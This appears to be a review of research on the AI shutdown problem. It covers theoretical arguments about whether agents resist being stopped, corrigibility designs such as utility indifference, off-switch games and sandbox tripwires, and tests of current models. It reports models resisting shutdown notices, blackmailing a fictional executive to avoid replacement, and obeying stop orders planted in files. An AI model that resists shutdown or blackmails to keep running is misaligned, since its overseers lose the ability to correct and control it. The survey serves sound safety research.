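Thorstad considers it implausible that every pattern of values that fits an agent's past is equally likely. Suppose you come across an unattended albino snake and have never seen one before. You could walk away, steal it or use it to frighten children. If the assumption were true, the chance that you would walk away would be at most one half, and would fall with each bad option added to the list. But you have learned that stealing is wrong, and you apply this to the new snake. Thorstad argues that modern AI models also learn general concepts such as theft, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. It could likewise learn that it should honour requests to stop.

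His companion paper objects to Turner, Smith and colleagues' theorem, which counts goals in a similar way. Engineers could replace the single "off" state with a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If the network were large enough, most goals would favour entering it, and the shutdown problem would be easy to solve. Anyone who replies that a capable agent would see counting sheep as no more useful to it than being off must accept that the number of available states, which the original argument relied on, is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

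These objections seriously weaken the 90 per cent figure, but they do not show that training will produce agents that accept shutdown. Rewarding agents for finishing tasks could teach them to avoid shutdown, although including many requests to stop in their training could teach them to comply. Thorstad accepts that current methods may give models too little experience of such requests, and that including more could improve safety.

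He also relies on language models' grasp of morality. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up its research. But a model can give the right answer and still act differently, as Mythos 5 often did in the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues.

The size of the change from training to use also matters. Gunter, Krakovna and colleagues studied small changes rather than a complete break. They considered an agent for which every near-optimal strategy leads to shutdown within a certain average number of steps. They proved that in a sufficiently similar setting, strategies close enough to optimal will take less than one extra step on average, provided the agent does not "play dead". Developers who can keep real use close to their tests therefore have less to fear than Krakovna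 and Kramar's result suggests, but this guarantee requires them to know the agent's goal.

### From an incentive to a forecast

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that people's power to override an agent lowers the agent's chance of achieving almost any goal. An early shutdown gets in the way of any goal that takes time to achieve. Gallow had found no general bias towards survival among randomly chosen desires, but Clark's argument does not rely on choosing goals at random.

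Clark's argument applies only to an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. An agent that thinks people might know better, about its goal or its methods, has a reason to leave them in control. Clark therefore agrees with much of Thorstad's reasoning about requests. He also accepts that knowing the direction of the pressure but not its strength gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

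Predicting whether an agent would resist shutdown would require real values for the quantities invented in the button example: how much the agent loses by stopping, how likely it thinks a shutdown is, how much it loses by tampering, and how much it cares about harm to others. Thornley argues that nobody understands current systems well enough to measure how strong their aversions are.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion about power in general. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that in many situations we cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Prediction becomes easier when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The theory may therefore be more useful for predicting the behavior of the agents people fear than that of today's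 agents.

Developers can still use Thornley's theorems to test a claim that an agent is safe. An agent that meets all six of his original conditions and prefers to keep running will tamper with its shutdown button if it loses nothing by doing so. Anyone who is 99 per cent sure that an agent would leave the button alone in that situation must be at least 99 per cent sure that it breaks one of the conditions or doesn't prefer to keep running. They should be able to say which, and to show that this remains true when the agent could gain far more by tampering than it ever could in training.

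## Designs for agents that accept being stopped

Designers have tried several ways to remove an agent's reason to tamper with its shutdown button. They can reward the agent for stopping, make it treat a shutdown request as useful information, or give it no preference about how long it runs. They can also make stopping its main goal or highest priority, or train it on written rules about accepting human control.

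### Paying an agent for stopping

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI with unknown motives and a person ready to blow it up at the first hint of defection. The threat alone achieves little, because a very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

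Soares and colleagues worked out a version of this for a shutdown button. When someone presses the button, the agent receives a correction on top of its reward for stopping. The correction equals the reward the agent could have expected if nobody had pressed the button, minus the reward it expects from stopping. Suppose, as before, that running is worth 10 and stopping is worth 1. The correction is then 9, so the agent gets 10 either way. If blocking the button would reduce its reward by 2, the agent would end up with only 8, so it leaves the button alone.

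A fixed reward for being shut down would fail once the agent's prospects changed. If shutdown alone is worth 1 to the agent, a reward of 9 raises that to 10. An agent that then found an opportunity that made running worth 20 would have a reason to resist shutdown. If running were worth only 4, it would have a reason to get itself stopped. The reward therefore has to change with the value of running, to 19 in the first case and 3 in the second.

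Soares and colleagues proved that until someone presses the button, this agent behaves exactly like one that believes nobody ever will. It therefore has no reason to block the button, but also no reason to prepare for a shutdown. Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. It can include code that halts the machines safely when someone presses the button, but the extra work lowers the value of the project from 10 to 9.9. The agent would omit the code, even though a shutdown would then leave the machines running, at a loss of 1,000.

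| | Software that halts the machines | Software that ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses the button | 9.9 | 10 |
| Value if someone does, before the correction | 1 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 8.9 | 1,010 |
| Value if someone does, after the correction | 9.9 | 10 |

The correction compensates the agent for the disaster, so it chooses the dangerous software to gain 0.1. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens no matter how small the gain or how large the loss.

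In their other example, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10. If the arm presses the button, the correction gives the agent the same 10, so it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might instead plan to do something destructive whenever events went badly, so that people would press the button.

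Soares and colleagues thought that reasoning differently about the button might solve the coin problem, but that the software problem was harder. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found a further weakness in a simpler scheme, which calculates the compensating reward only when the agent reaches a point where people can stop it. The agent has no reason to resist at that point, but may still have a reason to avoid reaching it.

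Later designs fix some of these faults. Carey and Everitt describe a variant called causal indifference, which removes the agent's incentive to influence the shutdown instruction but still gives it a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid creating agents that nobody can correct. In 2023 they judged that no algorithm yet met all the criteria of Soares and colleagues. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for converting any goal into one that leads the agent to accept shutdown, with no reason to prevent or cause it. An extension of the method covers new agents that the agent creates.

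### Learning as if nobody had intervened

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions by trial and error, without knowing what a shutdown button is. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Working outside now earns an average reward of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator wanted it to fetch boxes.

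Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than as a fact about the warehouse. Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning calculates an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the value of the *best* next action, even if the robot then does something else. If we ignore later rewards and the time spent going out, Q-learning gives going outside a value of 1, because the best action there is to carry a box. A related method, Sarsa, uses the next action the robot *actually* takes. It averages the trips that end in a shutdown with the others, which gives a value of 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning already ignores interruptions in the long run, and that a simple change makes Sarsa do so too.

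The proof requires the button to fail sometimes during training, because a robot that people always stop in a certain place may never learn what it could do there. The button's reliability must rise towards 100 per cent over time. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance of failure after *t* steps is a constant divided by the logarithm of *t*. If the constant is 1, the button still fails about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable but gives the robot fewer chances to explore.

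Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether the result extends to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of learning the value of each action. Developers commonly train language models with such methods. A language model can also read about shutdown buttons, so making it ignore its own past interruptions would not by itself stop it from planning around future ones. Some interruptions should affect an agent's plans, though. If people switch a robot off every night at two o'clock, it should put down anything fragile by then. Orseau and Armstrong think such cases may need a completely different solution.

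### Deferring because people know better

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes an agent with a reason to want its off switch to work. The agent tries to do what a person wants but is not sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The person knows which value is correct, but the agent does not. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent defers to a person who judges perfectly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent therefore defers without any special rule about shutdown.

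If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, however, deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. An error rate of 10 per cent lowers this to 4.6, which is still much better than the alternatives. If the person is wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time, the agent does best to switch itself off instead of deferring.

The agent's own confidence is a bigger problem. The more certain it is that an action is good, the less it gains by asking.

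| Agent's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to someone wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With a perfect judge, deferring is never worse than acting. With the fallible one, the agent does better to bypass the person once it is more than about 95 per cent confident. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) generalises the result in the bottom row, proving that an agent with no uncertainty should never defer to a person who makes errors. But designers can't simply make the agent as uncertain as possible, because a very uncertain agent asks so often that it is of little use, as Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues note in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017).

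People want an off switch mainly for agents that are confident and wrong, since bypassing the person does little harm on average when the agent's confidence is justified. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose designers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by showing their displeasure. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants give more satisfaction, and it would collect evidence about that. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because its goal doesn't allow for the possibility that drugging them is wrong. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that the off-switch game assumes the agent is already trying to do what the person wants, and that getting it to do so is itself a hard problem.

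The philosopher Sven Neth raised two more objections in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), one of which is that an agent may not value learning. An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by getting free information, but an agent with a different attitude to risk might prefer to go without it. If Bales is right that capable systems need not maximise expected utility, designers can't assume that an agent will value learning.

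Neth also objects that even an agent that values learning may not be certain that deferring will teach it what people really want. Suppose the agent thinks the action has an 80 per cent chance of being good. Acting is then worth 4 and deferring is worth 8 − 12*e*, where *e* is how often the agent expects the person to be wrong. The agent will therefore bypass anyone it expects to be wrong more than a third of the time. Whether it defers depends on its opinion of the person's judgement, which may be mistaken.

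Current training data could make an agent trust human judgment less. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, observes that developers usually make human raters pick the better of two answers, even when a rater can't compare them. The rater may then choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. An agent that assumes one answer must be better will conclude that the rater is unreliable, and will have less reason to defer.

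People may also know less than the agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when each side has information the other lacks, an agent helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid shutdown. For example, the agent may have checked that an action is safe, but the person would refuse it because they have not seen the evidence. Letting them communicate never lowers their expected joint payoff, but limited communication can make the agent defer less often. This is a problem for any design that relies on deference, because people will probably know least about what the most capable agents are doing.

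### No preference between short and long runs

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent that prefers one outcome to another only if both take the same length of time. For example, it prefers five coins to three when both runs are the same length, but has no preference between a short run and a long one, however many coins each contains. "POST" stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens from start to shutdown.

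Under some further conditions, Thornley proves that this agent will choose as though it could not affect how long it runs. In the button example, blocking the button raises the agent's expected reward from 5.5 to 8. But blocking lowers the reward for a run of either length, from 10 to 8 if the agent keeps running and from 1 to −1 if people stop it, so the agent does not block the button. It also has no reason to give up reward to get the button pressed.

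In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested a way to train agents that accept being stopped. They define preference by how an agent behaves, so an agent with no preference between a short and a long run should choose between them at random. Their agents collect coins in small grid mazes, where each run ends after a set number of moves unless the agent presses a button that delays the end.

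Each agent plays the same maze 32 times, choosing a short or long run each time. Its reward is higher when it collects a larger share of the coins available in a run of that length, but shrinks each time it repeats a length. In the language-model version, each earlier run of the same length multiplies the reward by 0.8. If an agent has chosen the long run three more times than the short one, another long run earns about half as much as an equally good short one (0.8³ = 0.512). The agent cannot tell the runs apart, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

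Cullen and colleagues measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each length. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the same length 90 per cent of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects, out of those available in a run of the length it chose. Suppose a short run has 1 coin available and a long run has 10. An agent that chooses each length half the time, and collects 1 coin in short runs and 8 in long ones, has a usefulness of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

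The experiments used two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model that chose between written options. All results below are from mazes or prompts the agents had not seen in training.

| Agent | Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | New method | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
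| A2C | New method | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | New method | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The maze agents trained in the new way were less useful than the ordinary ones in the training mazes but more useful in mazes they had not seen. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept these agents from memorising details of the training mazes. The retrained language model chose the best short option 564 times in 1,000 and the best long option 436 times, and never chose an inferior one.

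They then offered the language model a chance to reduce human oversight by influencing its overseer. It did so 91 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 47 per cent after the new method. The drop is large, but a model that had learned to choose between two options at random would score about 50 per cent.

*Towards shutdownable agents*, a later LessWrong post about the work, gives better evidence. The researchers retrained two larger models and tested them on 500 prompts in which influencing the shutdown time raised the expected score but lowered the score for a run of any given length. The average probability of influencing it fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. If retraining had only made the models choose at random, both figures would have moved towards 0.5. Retraining also reduced the share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the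 most likely choice from more than half to almost none for each model.

A probability of 0.23 or 0.30 is still far too high for a safety measure. The Llama model also overgeneralized from its training, becoming less likely to influence the shutdown time even when doing so improved its score at every length. The models only chose between written options, and the researchers have not yet tested the method on agents that work with real software.

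Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. In the example with 1 coin in a short run and 10 in a long one, an ordinary agent chooses the long run and collects 10 coins. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5 coins, yet it still gets the maximum usefulness score of 1. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and miss almost half of the available coins. Thorstad notes that the number of coins lost can grow without limit.

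He compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be better off if they have kept their money. The reasoning fails because paying the tax makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can in a run of each length but ignores its power to choose the longer run.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They use it because an agent that reliably chose the longer run would have the preference they want to remove. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in that ordinary sense, because they would act like ordinary agents that are certain they can't change how long they run. The maze exaggerates the loss for agents whose running time people control. An office assistant that people switch off at six o'clock is no less useful if it is unwilling to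 postpone the shutdown. The objection is stronger for a robot that has to look after itself, because it might neglect to recharge if its training treated a flat battery as a shutdown.

Another gap in the proposal is that a neutral agent might create new agents if this helped it in runs of every length. A participant defending the proposal in the LessWrong discussion concedes this, but argues that the agent would not go to extra trouble to hide it, so people would probably notice, and that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral.

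The case for the method depends heavily on whether neutrality is easier to teach than good values. Thornley expects it is, because developers can easily observe how long a run lasts and so reward the agent accurately, while human values are complicated and hard to score. If he is right, an agent with bad goals might still accept being stopped. The researchers plan to test this by comparing how well neutrality and other safety conditions carry over to unfamiliar situations.

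### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an agent the final goal of being shut down. Like Conitzer's version, the design works as a tripwire for agents able to escape human control. Unlike an ordinary off switch, it does not depend on people noticing the danger in time. People can get useful work from such an agent by offering to shut it down in return for completing a task.

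Conitzer would make pressing a simple off switch the agent's main goal and helpful work its secondary goal. The agent would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would be enough to escape it and reach the switch just outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it. The agent does its helpful work unless it can escape the inner sandbox, in which case it goes straight to the switch.

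The designers would need to provide a way for the agent to shut down for every dangerous ability. If they worry about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a web page that shuts the agent down when it visits. If they worry about manipulation, they can provide puzzles about what other people believe that are easier to solve than manipulating an operator, and open the inner sandbox to an agent that solves them. They might not have provided a way to shut down for an ability they did not anticipate.

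Soares and colleagues worry that a shutdown-seeking agent would do harm to get people to stop it. This concern applies mainly when the agent cannot reach the switch itself, and Goldstein and Robinson consider the problem less serious than it appears. But Conitzer describes other ways the agent could cause damage. It might first build other AI systems to make sure it stayed off, or delay its shutdown while it arranged better conditions for it. Training that rewards finishing every assigned task could also lead the agent to complete its secondary goal before shutting down, by drastic means if necessary.

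People could also defeat the design. A company whose best agent keeps switching itself off earns nothing from it, and might strengthen the inner sandbox after each shutdown until the agent stays on. The tripwire would then no longer go off at the level of ability it was meant to detect. Or the agent might work well for years, and people might come to depend on it, before it found a way to shut itself down.

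### Making shutdown an absolute priority

An agent that merely dislikes tampering will still tamper when it has enough to gain, as Thornley's argument about weak aversions showed. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this with a lexicographic ranking. The agent first compares its options by whether they comply with a shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. It therefore prefers complying and achieving nothing to disobeying and achieving a million units of value. If people tell the agent to keep running, it complies by continuing, so it has no general preference for being off.

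Under this ranking, no finite reward can make the agent disobey, but the ranking's strictness causes a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one more inspection of the off switch would raise the chance of a successful shutdown from 99.9999 to 99.99991 per cent. If the agent always ranks a higher chance of compliance first, it will do the inspection whatever else it must sacrifice, and then look for another. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" could use up valuable resources checking it repeatedly. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking would also be hard for an agent to learn from data about people's preferences.

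*Absolutist AI* (2023) suggests giving the agent duties, so that designers don't have to balance the value of running against the value of stopping. The agent may prefer that nobody press the shutdown button, but it has a duty not to interfere with the button and to comply when someone presses it. However, the agent still has a reason to look for loopholes. If its duty covers only the physical button, for example, the agent might persuade the operator not to press it. Designers would have to word the duties precisely and make sure that training instilled them, which is the general problem of alignment.

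### Rules that developers write down

Leading developers now take a less mathematical approach. They describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language and train models to follow the description. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to generally prioritise not undermining legitimate human oversight over its other values. Claude may object to an instruction to stop and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or copy itself elsewhere to avoid shutdown or retraining.

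Anthropic wants Claude not to resist being shut down, because training may have given a model bad values without the model or anyone else noticing. If someone has stolen Claude, Anthropic wants it to stop helping, but still not to resist being shut down.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, forbids a model to adopt goals beyond those its instructions give it, and lists self-preservation, evading shutdown and gathering resources as examples of such goals. This rule addresses a desire to survive for its own sake. It less clearly addresses instrumental convergence, because a model would have to learn that the ban also covers avoiding shutdown as a means to an assigned goal.

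Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, addresses that conflict by placing human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked around the rules when their tasks seemed impossible. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

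Written rules have an advantage over a formula because a language model already has some understanding of what "stop" means. It may recognise that hiding a warning from an operator breaks the spirit of a shutdown rule, even if nobody listed that case. This fits Thorstad's argument that models learn general concepts and can apply them to new situations. But none of these documents comes with a proof like those for the simpler designs, and a model that can explain a rule correctly may not follow it under pressure. Developers therefore have to test whether training has made the model follow the rule.

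## How current models respond when told to stop

Researchers have mainly tested models either by staging a conflict between stopping and the model's task or future, or by asking the model to stop during ordinary work. Models resist far more often in the staged conflicts.

### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a notice warned that running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

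Those figures are weak evidence of disobedience, because the models had a task to finish and had not been told to allow the shutdown. The runs that included such an instruction are more informative. Adding it to the user's message cut resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

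The position of the instruction mattered too. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) reports that moving the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt made most models more likely to resist. It should have been most effective there, because the system prompt is standing text from the developer that normally outranks anything a user types. Over more than 100,000 runs, he found that some models resisted up to 97 per cent of the time despite explicit instructions to allow shutdown.

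Perez concludes that even a firm instruction is only one more consideration for a model to weigh. That fits Grok 4 well, but in the same evidence a single sentence almost eliminated resistance in o3. Developers could not easily have predicted these results, and putting the rule in the most authoritative place would often have made the model less obedient.

Thorstad warns against drawing large conclusions from the study. It used a single task in which continuing harmed nobody, and he thinks the problem lay largely with Grok 4. He is right about the runs in which the user's message included an instruction to comply, but not about the runs without an instruction.

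### Ambiguity or self-preservation

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda rebuilt the maths test to find out why models resisted. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting a model as compliant only if its next action was to run the command that shut it down. Trying to hand in its answers early counted as a failure. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

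| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs in each of the last three conditions. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when it expected to be wiped, and should still have resisted after finishing its work. Google DeepMind therefore attributes the original behaviour to unclear instructions. The user had asked the model both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, without saying which mattered more. Some failures occurred because the model thought accepting shutdown meant doing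 nothing, when it had to run the command. The clearer instructions corrected that too.

A perfect score in 1,000 runs is still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns. The DeepMind team accepts that more runs might reveal failures. It also did not test Grok 4, and o3 had already complied with Palisade's simpler instruction almost every time.

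In the team's version of the test, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than the team's own. Some wording evidently works, but a developer cannot be sure of having found it. The team describes this as a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, rather than as evidence that the model has its own agenda.

A critic discussing these results argued that ambiguity and instrumental convergence are compatible explanations. A model that avoids shutdown because it could not otherwise finish its task is reasoning just as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and it can reach the same conclusion again in each new task. The critic expected training on longer tasks to strengthen this reasoning, and doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful shortcut it might lead to.

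A defender of the DeepMind interpretation replied that it matters greatly where the goal comes from. If a goal comes from an instruction, another instruction can override it, and a developer can state that human control always comes first. A goal that a model acquired in training and carries from task to task might be harder to override. The maths test supports the defender's view of the 2025 models, but it did not include a trained goal of that kind for comparison.

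### Replacement at a fictional company

Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked at what models do before anyone asks them to stop. They gave each model control of a fictional company's email and let it send messages without human approval. The model could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. The researchers recorded how often each model threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

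Anthropic's chart of the results, as described by software developer Simon Willison, shows that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 per cent, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Fortune (2025) called 79 per cent the lowest rate, but the chart covers only five of the 16 models tested.

Anthropic emphasised that the scenarios were highly constructed and did not reflect typical use, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. NDTV notes that the models had only two options. The researchers had designed the scenarios so that a model could either accept its replacement or avoid it through harmful behaviour. In a more extreme version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", a model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and Perez reports that most models were willing to do so. The percentages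 therefore apply only to these scenarios and cannot be converted into a rate for ordinary use.

One result is hard to explain as an attempt to finish a task. The Decoder reports that many models still resorted to blackmail when the company was replacing them only to get better performance and their goals did not conflict with the company's. Some outputs cited distrust of the new model, and others claimed that the old model's survival was in the company's interest. However, these models had not been instructed to put shutdown before everything else, as the models in DeepMind's clearest condition had.

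Newer models behave better in the published scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small rerun of the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, using four models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-nano. The models refused or hedged, and many of the hedges were long refusals cut off by a length limit. But each condition had only three runs, and a model that chose blackmail a third of the time would avoid it in all three about 30 per cent of the time. The scenarios had also been public since 2025, so the models may have recognised them or been trained against them. The paper acknowledges that harder and less public scenarios would be a better test.

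### Interrupting ordinary programming work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can turn almost any recorded task into a shutdown test. The researchers cut the recording off partway, insert a request to stop, and see what a model does next. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (faults to repair in real programs), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs done by typing commands) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and a coding agent). They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests.

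A model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's cryptographic signature to confirm it came from a trusted operator. The researchers counted postponing, refusing and trying to continue the task as non-compliance. They blocked all task commands, so the results show what models tried to do, not whether they would have succeeded.

Overall non-compliance was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The table shows each model's rate, followed by its results on Terminal-Bench without signatures.

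| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signatures | Planted requests obeyed, no signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
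| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Most models did much worse when they could not verify a request, but the comparison exaggerates the change. Biyani and colleagues counted every reply that failed to stop as non-compliant in the runs without signatures, but put replies that neither stopped nor continued the task in a separate category in the runs with them.

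If failure to stop is the measure both with and without signatures, removing them on Terminal-Bench raises Qwen's failure rate from 26 to 47.5 per cent, Kimi's from 6 to 29 and Fable's from 6 to 23. DeepSeek's falls from 28.5 to 7 per cent, perhaps because the model had trouble with the required reply format. Being able to verify a request therefore seems to make most of the models more likely to stop, though the effect is smaller than it appears in the table.

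The wording of the request also had a large effect. Without signatures, 31 per cent of replies on Terminal-Bench failed to comply with a warning that the agent had nearly used up its computing budget, compared with 3 per cent for an emergency order from a human overseer. The budget warning also included an instruction to stop at once, but some models responded by hurrying. Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

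Models from the same company can differ widely too. In a smaller test without signatures, 19 models received a plain order to stop during SWE-bench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 failed to comply 44 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 complied every time.

### The reasons models gave

Biyani and colleagues used another AI system to label the reasons that models gave for not stopping when signatures were available. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason, given in 39 per cent of non-compliant replies, was that the request looked suspicious. Most of these replies came from Qwen, and few involved checking the signature. On SWE-chat, 26 per cent of non-compliant replies put the task first, and another 8 per cent said the work was nearly finished. On SWE-bench, more than half of the non-compliant replies gave no reason.

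Doubt about the sender cannot explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of non-compliant replies came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some of these failures were probably errors rather than open defiance. In about 18 per cent of the SWE-chat failures with a labelled reason, the model agreed to stop, asked for no delay and mentioned no unfinished work, but chose the command to postpone. The agent would keep running either way, but a mistaken command needs a different remedy from a model that puts its task first. The labels also record only what the models wrote, which may not be what caused their behaviour.

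### Stopping for the wrong person

An agent that stops for anyone is also unsafe, because an outsider could disable it with a false request. To test this, Biyani and colleagues hid the overseer's emergency order in files and database results that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The agents had no way to check signatures, and the right response was to continue the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never did.

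Gemini was among the models that obeyed genuine unsigned requests most often, and Qwen obeyed them least often. Some of Qwen's apparent resistance may therefore be the same caution that protected it from false requests. A low rate of non-compliance does not by itself show that a model can identify who is entitled to stop it. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, obeyed genuine unsigned requests most often, but it also obeyed 12 of the 32 false ones.

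Deployed agents face the same danger. Perez describes one that took orders from a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. It shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Signatures should help with both kinds of failure, but only if agents check them. Biyani and colleagues did not repeat the planted requests with signatures available.

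### Shutdown among other failures

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested for harmful behaviour in more ordinary circumstances. It used language models to generate workplace scenarios in which nobody asks for anything harmful. Each contains a safe way to solve the problem and an incentive to use a harmful one. In one scenario, a hospital is overwhelmed with patients, and an agent could work faster by sending their records to an outside service. The researchers ran 21 models as agents with working software tools and had GPT-4o judge whether the agents did anything risky.

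On average, the agents took a risky action in 20.9 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 26.0 per cent where the temptation was to save effort and 15.8 per cent where the agent faced shutdown or new restrictions. The 15.8 per cent figure includes any risky action in those scenarios, such as deceiving someone or leaking data, so it does not measure how often agents refused to stop.

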